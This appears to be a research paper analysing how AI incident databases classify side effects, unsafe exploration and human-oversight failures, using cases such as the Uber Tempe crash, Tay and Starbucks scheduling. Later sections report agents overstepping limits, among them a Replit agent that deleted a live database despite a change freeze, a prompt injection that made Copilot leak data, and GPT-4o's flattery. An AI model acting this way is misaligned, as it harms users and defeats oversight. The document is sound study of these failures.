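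This looks like a side effect because the software's objective covered staffing costs but not the workers' need for a steady income. The objective included no penalty for moving a shift at the last minute, just as the cleaning robot's included none for breaking the vase. Hoffmann classes the case as "integration harm", an unintended side effect of putting a working system in the wrong setting.

A CSETv0 coder should have filed the Starbucks incident under specification, but the coders seem to have left the cause blank. The cause is the first CSETv0 field on Tay's page, but the Starbucks page shows neither a cause nor a level of autonomy. If the coders left the cause blank, the incident is in neither the 45 specification incidents nor the 22 unclear ones, so even the upper limits calculated from those tallies leave it out. Nine of the 100 incidents have no autonomy level. If all nine also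 lack a cause, the coders named a cause for at most 69 incidents rather than 78.

The coders did record the harm, but in a way that makes the case easy to overlook. A developers' copy of *Incident 10* lists the harm as psychological and its severity as "negligible", which in CSETv0 means a minor inconvenience or expense that is easily remedied. Hoffmann, writing for the same research centre in 2025, says the system "severely affected workers' financial stability". Anyone who filtered out negligible incidents, or searched for financial harm, would miss the case and so never ask about its cause.

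CSETv1 has no field for the cause. It codes the incident under accommodation and food service, a sector with only six coded incidents, so a reader who already knew about the case could find it quickly, but someone looking for side effects would have no reason to search there.

GMF does best. Its coders marked "underspecification" as a known technical failure, and "tuning issues" and "misconfigured aggregation" as potential ones. In everyday language, an underspecified objective leaves something out, which is very close to a side effect. In machine learning, however, underspecification usually means that many different models fit the training data and do equally well in tests but behave differently in use. It isn't clear which meaning the coders intended. A search for "side effect" would miss the Starbucks incident, while a search for "underspecification" would find it, probably mixed with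 cases that fit the machine learning meaning.

The language model that applies the MIT code set chose subdomain 6.2, "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which accurately describes what happened to the baristas but not why it happened. What appears to be an older test copy, also titled *Incident 10*, has 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which is one of the four codes that might cover an oversight failure. A search for oversight failures would therefore once have returned the Starbucks incident. That result is defensible, because a manager who defers to a bad schedule is not overseeing it, and the AI Incident Database's *Report 17* says a barista in Atlanta told a reporter that a manager blamed the software for her erratic hours.

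The intent value also differs. It is "unintentional" in the test copy and "intentional" on the current page. "Unintentional" is the MIT value closest to a side effect, so a researcher who searched that field for side effects would have found the case only in the test copy.

"Intentional" can be defended, and so can the view that the unstable hours were never a side effect. Starbucks wanted to cut labour costs by matching staffing to customer numbers, so the software saved money by changing workers' hours as those numbers changed. On this view, an employer imposed hard terms on its workers, and calling the result a side effect makes a management decision sound like a technical accident.

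This is a serious objection, but a side effect can be foreseen. The label depends on whether the objective left out the workers or the company considered their hardship and accepted it. A penalty for late changes would have made the schedules steadier but somewhat less efficient. After the bad press, a Starbucks executive urged store managers to "go the extra mile" to improve schedules, which suggests the company didn't consider the instability essential. Hoffmann concedes that outsiders can seldom see how such decisions were made, and treats harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. On that assumption, "side effect" is a reasonable label but not a certain one.

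### Tempe: a car that didn't brake and an operator who didn't look

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported, based on documents released by investigators, that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. Police found evidence that the car's human operator, whose job was to take over when needed, was streaming a television show on her phone until about the time of the crash. The NTSB listed her inattention first in its account of the cause.

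The press covered the operator's part in the crash. Of the 25 reports that the AI Incident Database holds on it, eight have headlines about her. In the recording formula, *d*ₖ is practically 1 for this incident, so if the oversight failure is missing from the counts, the codes are the cause.

The oversight failure is missing from the MIT codes. The language model assigned 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the car, with AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. Code 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", would have described the operator, but the model could assign only one subdomain. A search of all four possible oversight codes would therefore miss the best-known oversight failure in the database, although the same search would once have returned the Starbucks incident.

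The timing value is also doubtful. The model labeled the crash "post-deployment", but Uber was testing its own car with its own operator, so "pre-deployment" fits the MIT definition better. A researcher who used this field to find accidents in testing would miss the crash.

Under CSETv0, a coder would likely assign both "specification" and "robustness" to the car's behaviour. Whether they would add "assurance" depends on how strictly they read the requirement that the system "could not be adequately monitored or controlled". Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", and an operator watching the road could have braked, so a strict reader would leave the code out. But former operators told CityLab, in an article also held in the AI Incident Database, how hard it was to stay vigilant when "nothing crazy happens with the car for months". Missy Cummings, who studies how people work with autonomous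 machines at Duke University, noted how little the car communicated with the person inside it. "Assurance" applies if the design made proper monitoring unrealistic.

Only eight of the 100 incidents in CSETv0's tallies involved a death, so a reader could work around this ambiguity by reading those eight individually. That would find the Tempe incident, but not oversight failures in which nobody died.

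The displayed CSETv1 values include little beyond the date and a "no" for intangible harm. The other fields would probably record one death, a clear link to the AI, a developer's test in operational conditions, and the middle level of autonomy. These codes describe a fatal supervised test on a public road. A search for that combination would find the crash, but the codes don't record the operator's inattention.

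The likely GMF tags are "generalization failure" and "tuning issues", with none for the operator. The second is based on a CNET story, the AI Incident Database's *Report 636*, which said that the sensors detected Herzberg but Uber's tuning led the software to treat an immediate reaction as unnecessary. The same tag would then cover both a fatal crash and a barista's unpredictable shifts.

Many people would object to calling Tempe an oversight failure. The car failed before the operator did, and experts quoted at the time spoke of a "catastrophic failure" of the technology. People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, as Hoffmann points out, and Uber gave the operator that task. The label could shift blame to her from Uber, which designed the arrangement.

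But oversight exists for the occasions when software fails, so almost every oversight failure involves some fault in the machine, and that fault can't be a reason to call the event something else. The label covers mechanisms as well as people, so it doesn't have to single out the operator. The NTSB listed Uber's supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The objection is a good reason to reject any form that allows only one cause per incident, because neither "the car failed" nor "the operator failed" adequately describes this crash.

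### Tay: a chatbot that learned in public

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". The chatbot was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours it had posted so many racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets that Microsoft withdrew it. In a statement stored on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page, Peter Lee apologised on the company's behalf for the "unintended" tweets. During a second, brief release, Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, and Microsoft took it offline again.

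The case resembles unsafe exploration because the system interacted with the public while it was still learning, with no reliable filter between what it picked up and what it posted.

The CSETv0 coders gave Tay all three causes: specification, robustness and assurance. The incident therefore appears in a search for any of them and adds one to each tally, but nothing in the codes connects it with learning. The only hint is in the field for data inputs, where the coders entered "Twitter users' input", which could also describe a system that reads tweets and never learns from them.

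They also gave Tay "medium" autonomy, which means that a human oversees the resulting action. "High" would seem to fit better, since Microsoft was deleting offensive tweets after Tay had posted them. Searching CSETv0 for "assurance" combined with a human overseer should be a good way to find failed oversight, but that search returns Tay, even though apparently nobody was approving its tweets.

The CSETv1 annotators answered "yes" to intangible harm for Tay and added a note about racist and misogynist content, far-right ideology and attacks on certain religions. To find the case as an example of exploration, a user would have to search for a learning method together with a test. The annotators probably entered "continuous learning" as the method, if they completed that field. They could reasonably disagree on the test questions, because Tay was open to anyone on Twitter but Microsoft described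 it as an experiment. The search would fail if either field were wrong or blank.

The likely GMF tag for Tay is "distributional bias", which was also applied to at least one other chatbot that insulted minorities. "Unsafe exposure or access" might also fit, because Microsoft left Tay open to hostile strangers. Neither tag would record that Tay learned from its users after release.

The MIT subdomain is 1.2, "exposure to toxic content", which describes the tweets but not how Tay came to write them. The causal fields differ between copies of the page. On the English page the main cause is "AI" and the outcome "unintentional", while on a Japanese copy, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, the main cause is "human" and the outcome "intentional". The copies most likely date from different runs of the classifier. Both answers are defensible, since users supplied the abuse and Tay repeated it,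 but a field that accepts only one answer omits either the users' part or Tay's. Both copies are coded "post-deployment", so searching "pre-deployment" incidents for dangerous experiments would not find Tay either.

Microsoft's own account matched the one in the Japanese copy. It blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to a TechRepublic article in the AI Incident Database. If that is the whole explanation, Tay was attacked and the case belongs with security incidents. But a company that lets a chatbot learn from strangers should expect some of them to be malicious, and the users' effort doesn't explain why Microsoft had built a system that would adopt their abuse within hours.

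A better objection is that Tay may not have been exploring. The usual account is that it learned from what people wrote to it, which is closer to imitation. If it never tried out replies to see which ones worked, its learning was unsafe but wasn't exploration. This objection is probably right, although only Microsoft could confirm whether it is.

The codes therefore left out less about Tay than about the other two incidents. Tempe was a clear and fully reported oversight failure, but the MIT codes did not capture it, and a strict CSETv0 coder would also miss it. Coders might not have used even a perfect code for unsafe exploration on Tay, and the low count would have been correct.

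### Where each problem can go

The table rates the code sets, regardless of how coders classified these incidents. "Own code" would mean a code for that problem alone, but no code set has one for any of the three problems. "Broader code" means a code that covers the problem together with other causes. "Scattered" means that several codes could each cover some of the cases. "None" means that no code describes the cause, so coders can record only the harm or the circumstances.

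Exploration counts as scattered in CSETv0 because coders could reasonably file it under either robustness or specification. The GMF column is provisional because a rarer tag may already exist, and any coder could add a new one. The GMF entry for side effects also depends on reading "underspecification" in its everyday sense.

| Problem | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | GMF | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Broader code (specification) | None | Broader code (underspecification) | None |
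| Unsafe exploration | Scattered (robustness, specification) | None | None | None |
| Oversight failure | Broader code (assurance) | None | None | Scattered (5.1, 5.2, 6.5, 7.4) |

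## What recoding the same reports finds

A failure can have a low count because it is rare or because the code set has no code for it. Recoding the same reports with a set that includes such a code should help show which, since the count should rise clearly only if the original codes were the problem. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough version of this test, because they recoded AI incidents with categories closer to oversight failure or side effects than most of those on the AI Incident Database (AIID). The evidence is fairly good for oversight failure, weak for side effects, and absent for unsafe exploration, which none of the studies had a code for.

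### Six mechanisms of harm

CSETv1 has no field for causes, but its annotators still had to trace how an AI system's behaviour led to harm before they could confirm a direct link. After CSET had worked through more than 200 incidents in this way, Hoffmann sorted the recurring patterns into six "mechanisms" of harm. Three are intentional: developers build a system to do harm, users misuse a harmless one, or attackers interfere with it. The other three are unintentional:

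- **AI failures** are errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight** occur when a person working with a system does not catch its mistakes or overrule them.
- **Integration harm** comes from a system that works as intended, in a setting that doesn't suit it.

CSET had coded these same incidents for harm, and the reports contained enough detail about causes for Hoffmann to recognise oversight failure as a recurring pattern. CSETv1's count of zero for oversight failure therefore resulted from its coding form.

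A list drawn from one set of incidents will fit that set, so Hoffmann also applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID, which had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. An incident could have several mechanisms. AI failures were by far the most common, with 89 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one.

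Hoffmann gives no number in the text for oversight failures or integration harm, but writes that most incidents arose from unintentional mechanisms. If "most" means more than half of the 200, at least 101 incidents had an unintentional mechanism. Only 89 involved an AI failure, so at least 12 must then have involved failed oversight or integration harm without one. The total for the two could be much higher, since both can occur alongside an AI failure.

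Twelve incidents in 200 is a modest minimum, but coders using CSETv1 would have recorded none of them. The result would be stronger if Hoffmann had reported how often a second coder agreed.

### Oversight failures under three definitions

Hoffmann's examples fit the wide sense of oversight failure well. In one, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test for someone else. Immigrants needed the test for United Kingdom visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. Flagging nearly every recording was a clear sign that the software wasn't working, but the reviewers judged the recordings one at a time, and apparently nobody checked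 how many had been flagged overall.

In other cases the person has little chance to intervene. NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, leaves the decision to the doctor. But many states require doctors to consult it, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences tend to follow the score, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get the drugs they need. American road safety regulators also found many crashes in which a car's autopilot had handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. Hoffmann's category covers both kinds of case without requiring a coder to decide whether the doctor or driver was at fault.

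The oversight category covers only people, so Hoffmann's scheme can record an automatic emergency brake that doesn't engage only as an AI failure. The category may also miss slow failures by organisations. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, and its errors affected more than 19% of them. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann presents this as an AI failure. It was also an oversight failure, and the scheme allows both labels, but a coder who thinks of oversight as one person watching one machine could easily leave out the oversight label. The category also doesn't cover the research problem of scalable oversight.

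A broader code produced a much larger number. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models and derived eight kinds of failure from their worries. Two of the researchers then coded all 874 incidents in the AIID on 13 January 2025, assigning every kind of failure that applied. After two trial rounds of 50 incidents, their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, reached 0.71. They resolved later disagreements as they went.

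Their closest code to oversight failure is "irresponsible and unintended use", which includes relying too heavily on a system's output. They applied it to 270 incidents (30.9%), making it the third most common code after unreliable models (440) and harmful or biased output (283). They describe a typical case in which a company automated layoffs without human oversight.

Rao and colleagues classified almost the same incidents with the MIT code set. Four of its codes could count as oversight codes, and the groups containing them made up about 7% at most, less than a quarter of Gao and colleagues' figure.

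A better code for oversight explains only part of this difference. Gao and colleagues' code also covers people who ask a system unsafe questions or use it for something its makers never intended, and the MIT code set would put many of those cases under misuse. Gao and colleagues could also give an incident several codes, and used about 1.5 on average, whereas Rao and colleagues' model seems to have assigned one domain to each. So 270 is not a count of oversight failures, but if even a third of those incidents involved one, there would be 90, or about 10% of the database, which is more than all the relevant MIT groups together.

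Gao and colleagues might easily have had no code for this kind of failure, which only six of their 16 interviewees raised. If they had kept only the concerns that at least half of the interviewees shared, its count would have been a structural zero. They would still have had a code for data leakage, which eight interviewees mentioned but which appeared in only 18 incidents.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, used a much narrower definition and got a much lower count. They selected 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of them practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They give no agreement figure in their description of the method. They coded 23 incidents (4.6%) as "improper use", which they defined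 as using AI for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards without properly reviewing the output.

A separate code for safety guardrails that fail or cause a new problem applied to at most 13 more incidents, depending on how many received both codes. Unlike Hoffmann's category, it covers mechanisms rather than people. Together, the two codes account for 4.6% to 7.2% of the incidents.

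The sample partly explains the low figure. The study covers only generative AI, so it leaves out driver-assistance crashes in which drivers had stopped paying attention. The instructions may have lowered the figure further. Li and colleagues allowed coders to record every failure that applied, but defined a failure as the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". They assigned 557 codes to 499 incidents, about 1.1 each. Asking for the most immediate cause probably discourages coders from adding a second one, much as a single-answer rule would.

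They did add a second cause when lawyers submitted court filings with citations that a chatbot had invented. They coded these incidents as both "hallucination" and "improper use" because the harm required a false citation and a lawyer who didn't check it.

The study also shows that how often a problem is recorded can depend on the field in which its code appears. Li and colleagues had "over-reliance" in their list of harms too, but used it only once. They could record only the two most severe harms per incident, and excessive trust will seldom be among them. But they recorded the closely related failure to check an AI's work as a cause in 23 of the same incidents.

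### Is integration harm a side effect?

In some cases, such as the Starbucks scheduling software, integration harm is also a side effect in the technical sense. Chicago's was an integration harm but not a side effect in that sense. Police there introduced ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest.

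This is integration harm, because the detector could work perfectly and still draw officers away from other calls. But it is at best a loose example of a side effect. The detector doesn't choose among actions, so a penalty in its objective would not have helped. The police would have had to respond to its alerts differently or not use it.

Some side effects are not integration harm. The cleaning robot that breaks a vase is working in an office, where it belongs, and its owner would probably call the accident a malfunction. Hoffmann defines AI failures broadly, as behaviour that developers, deployers and users generally don't expect, so a coder would probably record the broken vase as one. An unknown number of the 89 AI failures could therefore be side effects. A count of integration harm is neither an upper nor a lower limit on side effects, because it includes cases like ShotSpotter and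 leaves out cases like the vase.

Hoffmann assumed that harm in borderline cases was unintentional, which also affects the count by moving some cases from "harm by design" to "integration harm".

Gao and colleagues have no code for side effects. Li and colleagues come a little closer with "unanticipated use", which applied to six incidents and means that a developer failed to foresee a plausible use of the system. That code concerns what people do with a system rather than what its objective omits.

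Their list of harms contains a better example. Several magazines had closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors. Li and colleagues found no code for this in the earlier lists of harms they reviewed, so they created one, "overburdening ecosystems", and applied it to 26 incidents, about 5% of the sample. The chatbots wrote the stories users asked for, and the people harmed were the editors. It is debatable whether this is a side effect of the chatbots or only of how people used them. But the harm was already in the reports, and nobody could count it until there was a code for it.

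No similar result exists for unsafe exploration. A coder using Hoffmann's mechanisms would have to record a dangerous experiment as an AI failure, and one using Gao and colleagues' list would probably choose unreliability. The interviews help explain why that list has no code for unsafe exploration. Most of the developers worked with language, and all were building on models that somebody else had trained, so they had little reason to worry about a robot that learns by trial and error. A code set based on practitioners' concerns will tend to omit problems outside their work.

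### Codes that find too much

A new code's count starts at zero and can only rise, so a higher count does not by itself show that the old code set was at fault. The coders must also be applying the new code correctly. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is hard to establish, although it coded responses to incidents rather than their causes. The study used 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the responses that each article reported. The researchers then added nine codes to an existing list of 23 kinds of mitigation and had the model label the 6,893 entries for which it had usable results.

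One of the nine, "incident investigation", became the most common of all 32 codes. The model applied it to 2,250 entries, about a third of those it labelled. The older list had no separate code for investigations, so they would have fallen under "incident response and recovery" or "testing and auditing".

But the model was given only the names of the codes, not their definitions. Popchanovska and colleagues define an incident investigation as an analysis of what caused a particular incident. Without that definition, a model might also apply the code to a police inquiry or a company's promise to investigate a complaint. Two people who labelled a sample of 300 entries agreed well with each other (kappa 0.76) and even better with the model (0.84 and 0.88). But they were also given only the names, so their agreement shows that they understood the names in the same way, as Popchanovska and colleagues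 acknowledge. It doesn't show that the 2,250 entries fit the definition.

An oversight code would be at least as tempting to overuse, because nearly every accident involves somebody who might have prevented it, and the missed opportunity looks obvious afterwards. An overenthusiastic coder could add "failure of human oversight" to almost all of Hoffmann's 89 AI failures. A second coder with the same tendency would agree, so kappa would be high.

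It would help if coders had to name the person or mechanism that should have stopped the system, say when that person or mechanism could have acted, and cite a passage that supports both. Researchers could also include a decoy, a plausible code that they know fits none of the incidents, and see how often coders use it.

| Recoding | Incidents | Coders and agreement | Nearest codes to oversight failure | Nearest codes to side effects |
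|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | Random 200 from the AIID | No agreement figure | Failures of human oversight (at least 12 together with integration harm, if "most" means over half) | Integration harm |
| Gao and colleagues | 874 from the AIID | Two people, kappa 0.71 | Irresponsible and unintended use: 270 | None |
| Li and colleagues | 499 involving generative AI | Two people, consensus | Improper use: 23; failed guardrails: 13 | Unanticipated use: 6; overburdening ecosystems (a harm): 26 |
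| Popchanovska and colleagues | 9,705 entries, 6,893 labelled | Language model; two people checked 300, kappa 0.76 | None for causes; incident investigation (a response): 2,250 | None |

None of these studies ran a cleaner experiment in which two groups of coders get the same incidents and the same code set, but only one group gets the new code. Comparing the groups would show how many more cases coders record with the new code, and which codes they use for those cases without it. Still, it would be surprising if excessive coding explained all the oversight cases. Gao and colleagues would have to be wrong about nearly a third of the database, and Li and colleagues found 23 cases even with a strict definition. Coders do seem to record more oversight failures when they have a code for them, though how many more depends heavily on the definition.

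### Does the press choose the striking cases?

A count can also be low because the AIID depends on journalists, who prefer events that interest their readers. If press selection were the main reason, a new code would make little difference, because most of the incidents would be missing from the database. The count would vary more with the source of the incidents than with the code set.

Gao and colleagues found that 96% of the developers they surveyed considered it very or extremely important to check the contents of the data a model was first trained on. Coders could apply a code for failures of this kind to any of the 874 incidents, but they used it only four times. They recorded 27 problems in storing and managing data. Gao and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the database's focus on what users experience, which can include a chatbot's offensive replies but not the contents of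 its training data.

When Popchanovska and colleagues used the same model and the same codes on three sources, "incident investigation" applied to 40% of all their AIID entries, 27% of those from the AIAAIC Repository and 19% of those from the OECD's monitor. Much of the difference comes from entries where the model found no response, which made up 5% of the AIID's entries but 35% of the OECD's. The OECD collects its articles automatically, which is partly why Li and colleagues left its monitor out of their study.

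Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-represented because it is less spectacular than misuse, which has dominated recent public debate about generative AI. Li and colleagues expect databases to contain too many deepfakes and too few failures in design or development, which companies don't have to publicise. They add that people often hide their use of AI at work or university when it isn't allowed. When an employee passes on an AI's mistakes without checking them, the incident will usually reach a database only if it embarrasses somebody important.

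Press selection therefore probably lowers the counts of all three problems, including oversight failure. It can't explain why oversight failures were missing from CSETv1's tallies, since those incidents were already in the database. But recoding can't recover events that never entered the database, so the share of oversight failures that recoders find may still be far from the share among all incidents.

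### Reports that leave out the cause

If journalists usually left out the cause, recoders would often have to answer "unclear", and they would disagree when they guessed. They would also find more cases among incidents with many detailed reports than among those covered by one short article.

Hoffmann's 48 undecided incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, show that this is a real problem. The reports made clear that someone had intended harm, but not whether the developer or the user was responsible. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' kappa of 0.71 suggests that the reports usually contained enough for two readers to reach the same answer. But most of their codes describe things an outsider can see, such as offensive output or malicious use, and two readers could agree on all of those without knowing what a system's objective had left out.

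This explanation is therefore more convincing for side effects than for oversight failures, which outsiders can observe more easily.

One could measure the loss by coding each incident twice, first from its earliest report and then from all of them. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article per entry, which for the AIID was the first report linked to the incident. The first article about a crash normally appears before investigators have examined the car or questioned the driver. If coders recorded many more oversight failures after reading the later reports, missing information would be a large part of the problem. If the number hardly changed, the code set would be a more likely cause.

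### Definitions that require harm in use

Databases also exclude many failures on purpose. If the AIID's rules on harm and testing were the main cause of the low counts, recoding would raise the counts of failures in public use but leave the counts of failures during development close to zero. Rereading the AIID's "issues" (hazards that have not yet led to an incident) should then find more of the missing failures than rereading its incidents.

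A failure can get into the AIID without hurting anyone. According to Hoffmann, most of the attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm. In one, researchers found they could exploit flaws in Tesla's autopilot to make a car speed up and swerve into oncoming traffic. Security researchers look for such weaknesses deliberately and publish what they find, so journalists have something to report. A company whose robot damages a laboratory while learning has much less reason to tell anyone. The AIID's rules probably make it much harder to count cases of unsafe exploration, but the lack of publicity may matter just as much.

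Side effects are more often hard to record because an incident is understood as a single event. In the AIAAIC Repository, the event is also expected to be sudden. Li and colleagues note that harms that build up over months or years seldom appear in such databases. Hoffmann also excludes them, giving as an example how overreliance affects education. A side effect that makes thousands of people slightly worse off each week could do more damage than a crash without ever producing an event to record, so adding a code for it would not help.

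Gao and colleagues narrowed the range further during the interviews. When developers began to talk about indirect harms such as carbon emissions, the interviewer steered them back to concrete technical failures. This kept the study focused but made the interviews less likely to produce a code for harm outside a system's task.

### Are the failures simply rare?

If a failure is actually rare, its count should stay low even when the taxonomy has a clear code for it, coders can give several answers per incident, and the reports are detailed. Its count should also be low in sources that don't depend on the press, such as regulators' files or companies' own logs. A low count in a recoded press database meets only the first of these two conditions.

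Oversight failure does not look rare. Hoffmann mentions dozens of incidents involving cars with driver assistance as examples. Of the two smaller estimates in the table, one is a minimum and the other uses a strict definition and covers only generative AI, so neither is good evidence that the problem is rare.

It is unclear whether side effects are rare or just go unrecorded, because the nearest categories differ too much from the technical problem and the reports too often omit the system's objective. Coders could make progress by rereading a sample of AI failures and judging whether each system achieved its goal while damaging something else. They would need an "unclear" option and should report how often they used it. If they could judge most incidents and still found few side effects, it would be much more plausible that side effects are rare.

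Unsafe exploration is the most likely of the three to be rare in public, since few of the systems in the AIID seem to learn by trial and error. Only people who work in laboratories and on test sites could say how often it happens there.

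## Reporting schemes that ask about actions, controls and oversight

Developers and regulators can often find out things that journalists cannot, such as what a system's objective was or whether an alarm went off. Several recent schemes therefore include questions for whoever files or codes an incident about what the system did, which controls were in place or how people were involved. These schemes cover oversight failure best, since two of them have codes for part of it. Most side effects would have to be described in free-text answers, and no scheme has a code for unsafe exploration.

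### A registry for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) catalogues public disclosures about such systems. According to the paper *The Agent Incident Registry*, its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records as of 5 September 2026, covering events disclosed since 2022. They admitted a record only if they could open a source and quote the words that supported it.

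The fields cover five subjects:

| Subject | What the curators record |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The kind of system, such as a coding agent, and how independently it acted |
| Mechanism | What set the event off, and which of ten security problems it involved |
| Control | Any guardrails the sources mention, and whether something bypassed them |
| Agency | Whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output that a person acted on |
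| Outcome | Whether a real party suffered harm, or somebody only demonstrated that harm was possible |

Curators must complete these fields for every record, but may enter "unknown". *The Agent Incident Registry* compares this with what four other resources require. It rates the AIID "partial", because autonomy and causes appear only in its optional code sets. It rates the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT tracker "not explicit", meaning they may mention an agent's mechanism somewhere but don't require it. The comparison seems accurate, but AIR was almost certain to rate best because its own fields were the standard.

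The list of ten security problems comes from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. A record can have several of these codes, and 451 records have 964 in total. The other 36 records, mostly perception and planning failures in machines without generative AI, don't fit the list, so the curators marked them "out of scope". Readers can tell from this mark that the curators had no code to use, whereas a blank could also have meant that they had found nothing. But a crash like the one in Tempe would probably be marked the same way, and would then have no mechanism code for either the car or the operator.

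### What AIR's counts show

AIR's closest code to a side effect is "safety failure", which curators use only when no adversary triggered the event. It applies to 92 records, and in 82 of these the agent itself acted, for example by running destructive commands or publishing something unprompted. If curators gave this code to every side effect they recognised, they recognised at most 82, and possibly far fewer, because the code also covers ordinary malfunctions.

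One well-known record is hard to classify even with the facts available. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The deletion resembles a side effect because the agent destroyed something valuable during a coding task, but it may be more accurate to call it disobedience because the instructions covered the database. AIR's fields would contain much the same information if nobody had mentioned the database.

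Unsafe exploration has no code of its own. If an agent ran an unfamiliar command to find out what it does, curators would probably record a "no-adversary autonomous action", as they would for any other mistake that no adversary caused.

Several codes partly cover oversight failure. One of the problems OWASP lists, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", applies when a person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and then takes the harmful step. It doesn't cover a person who fails to stop an agent from taking the harmful step itself.

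The agency field shows that a person acted on the system's output in 36 records, but most of these can't be plain cases of someone trusting a faulty answer. Harm occurred in 31 of them. One of the 31 was a research demonstration, and the other 30 were either safety failures or attacks. Only ten safety failures involved anything other than the agent acting, so at least 20 of the 30 must have been attacks. An attack may well succeed because nobody checked the output, but the field doesn't show whether anyone was responsible for checking it.

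AIR's records can't be used to determine whether human approval prevents harm. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, harm occurred in 54% of records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of records about agents that needed a person's approval. But 23 of the 25 approval records came from researchers who had reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and such records almost never involve real harm. In a separate calculation on the full catalogue, the curators gave each autonomy group the same mix of disclosure routes, and the shares became 45% and 41%. Even those figures depend on only one or two records for some combinations of autonomy level and disclosure route.

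The control fields should be the most useful for studying oversight, but the sources don't include control outcomes for 390 of AIR's 487 records. If *Y* of *N* records are coded "yes" for a control failure and *U* are unknown, the true share of failures lies between *Y*/*N* and (*Y* + *U*)/*N*. The gap between these limits is *U*/*N*, which is 80 percentage points for AIR, whatever the other 97 records contain. The curators sensibly leave control outcomes out of their statistics. In the recording formula, requiring a field raises *c*ₖ but not *d*ₖ.

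One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked them all with the labels visible, so independent agreement was not measured. The curators disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which may help explain why AIR describes even accidents in terms of attacks, with an "attack surface" for every event.

AIR can still show what a set of tests leaves out, which doesn't require rates. Its curators compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker. A developer whose agent passed them all would have learned nothing about failures without an attacker, the kind in AIR's 92 safety records. The curators could show this only because they had a code for such failures.

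### The evidence a coder would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a way to investigate incidents and lists the records investigators would need. It separates three kinds of cause. System factors come from development, such as flawed training data or a badly written standing instruction. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

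The agent framework draws on methods from aviation, where one widely used scheme sorts causes into four levels, including "unsafe supervision". The agent framework has no equivalent level. Its list includes an agent's failure to monitor its own tools but omits a person's failure to monitor the agent.

The framework has no single category for side effects. The cause might be an unclear task, a poor choice between options, or feedback that taught the agent a bad trade-off between goals. A gap in a reward function can count as a system factor or a contextual one, and investigators should use whichever category helps them find a remedy. That advice is good for fixing one system, but it would make counts unreliable, because two investigators could file the same gap under different categories. Exploration has no category either. "Learning methods" covers what the agent retains from training, not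 what it tries while it learns.

The list of evidence is more useful for the three problems than the list of causes. A small accident from 2024 shows why. A user asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent changed the computer's system and left it unusable. Several kinds of record would help a coder classify this:

- **The prompts** would show what the user had asked for and whether any instruction protected the computer's settings.
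- **The tool's state before and after** would show what the agent had changed. Other things may have changed in the meantime, though, as with the distance measure that Amodei and colleagues rejected.
- **The log of commands** would show whether the changes were a step towards connecting or something the agent took up afterwards.
- **The agent's written reasoning** might show whether it ran a command just to see the result, although such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.
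- **Timestamps** would show how long it ran with nobody watching.

Public accounts usually lack all of these. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories described the attack but left open whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

A developer with full access to its model may still be unable to explain why an incident happened. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly.

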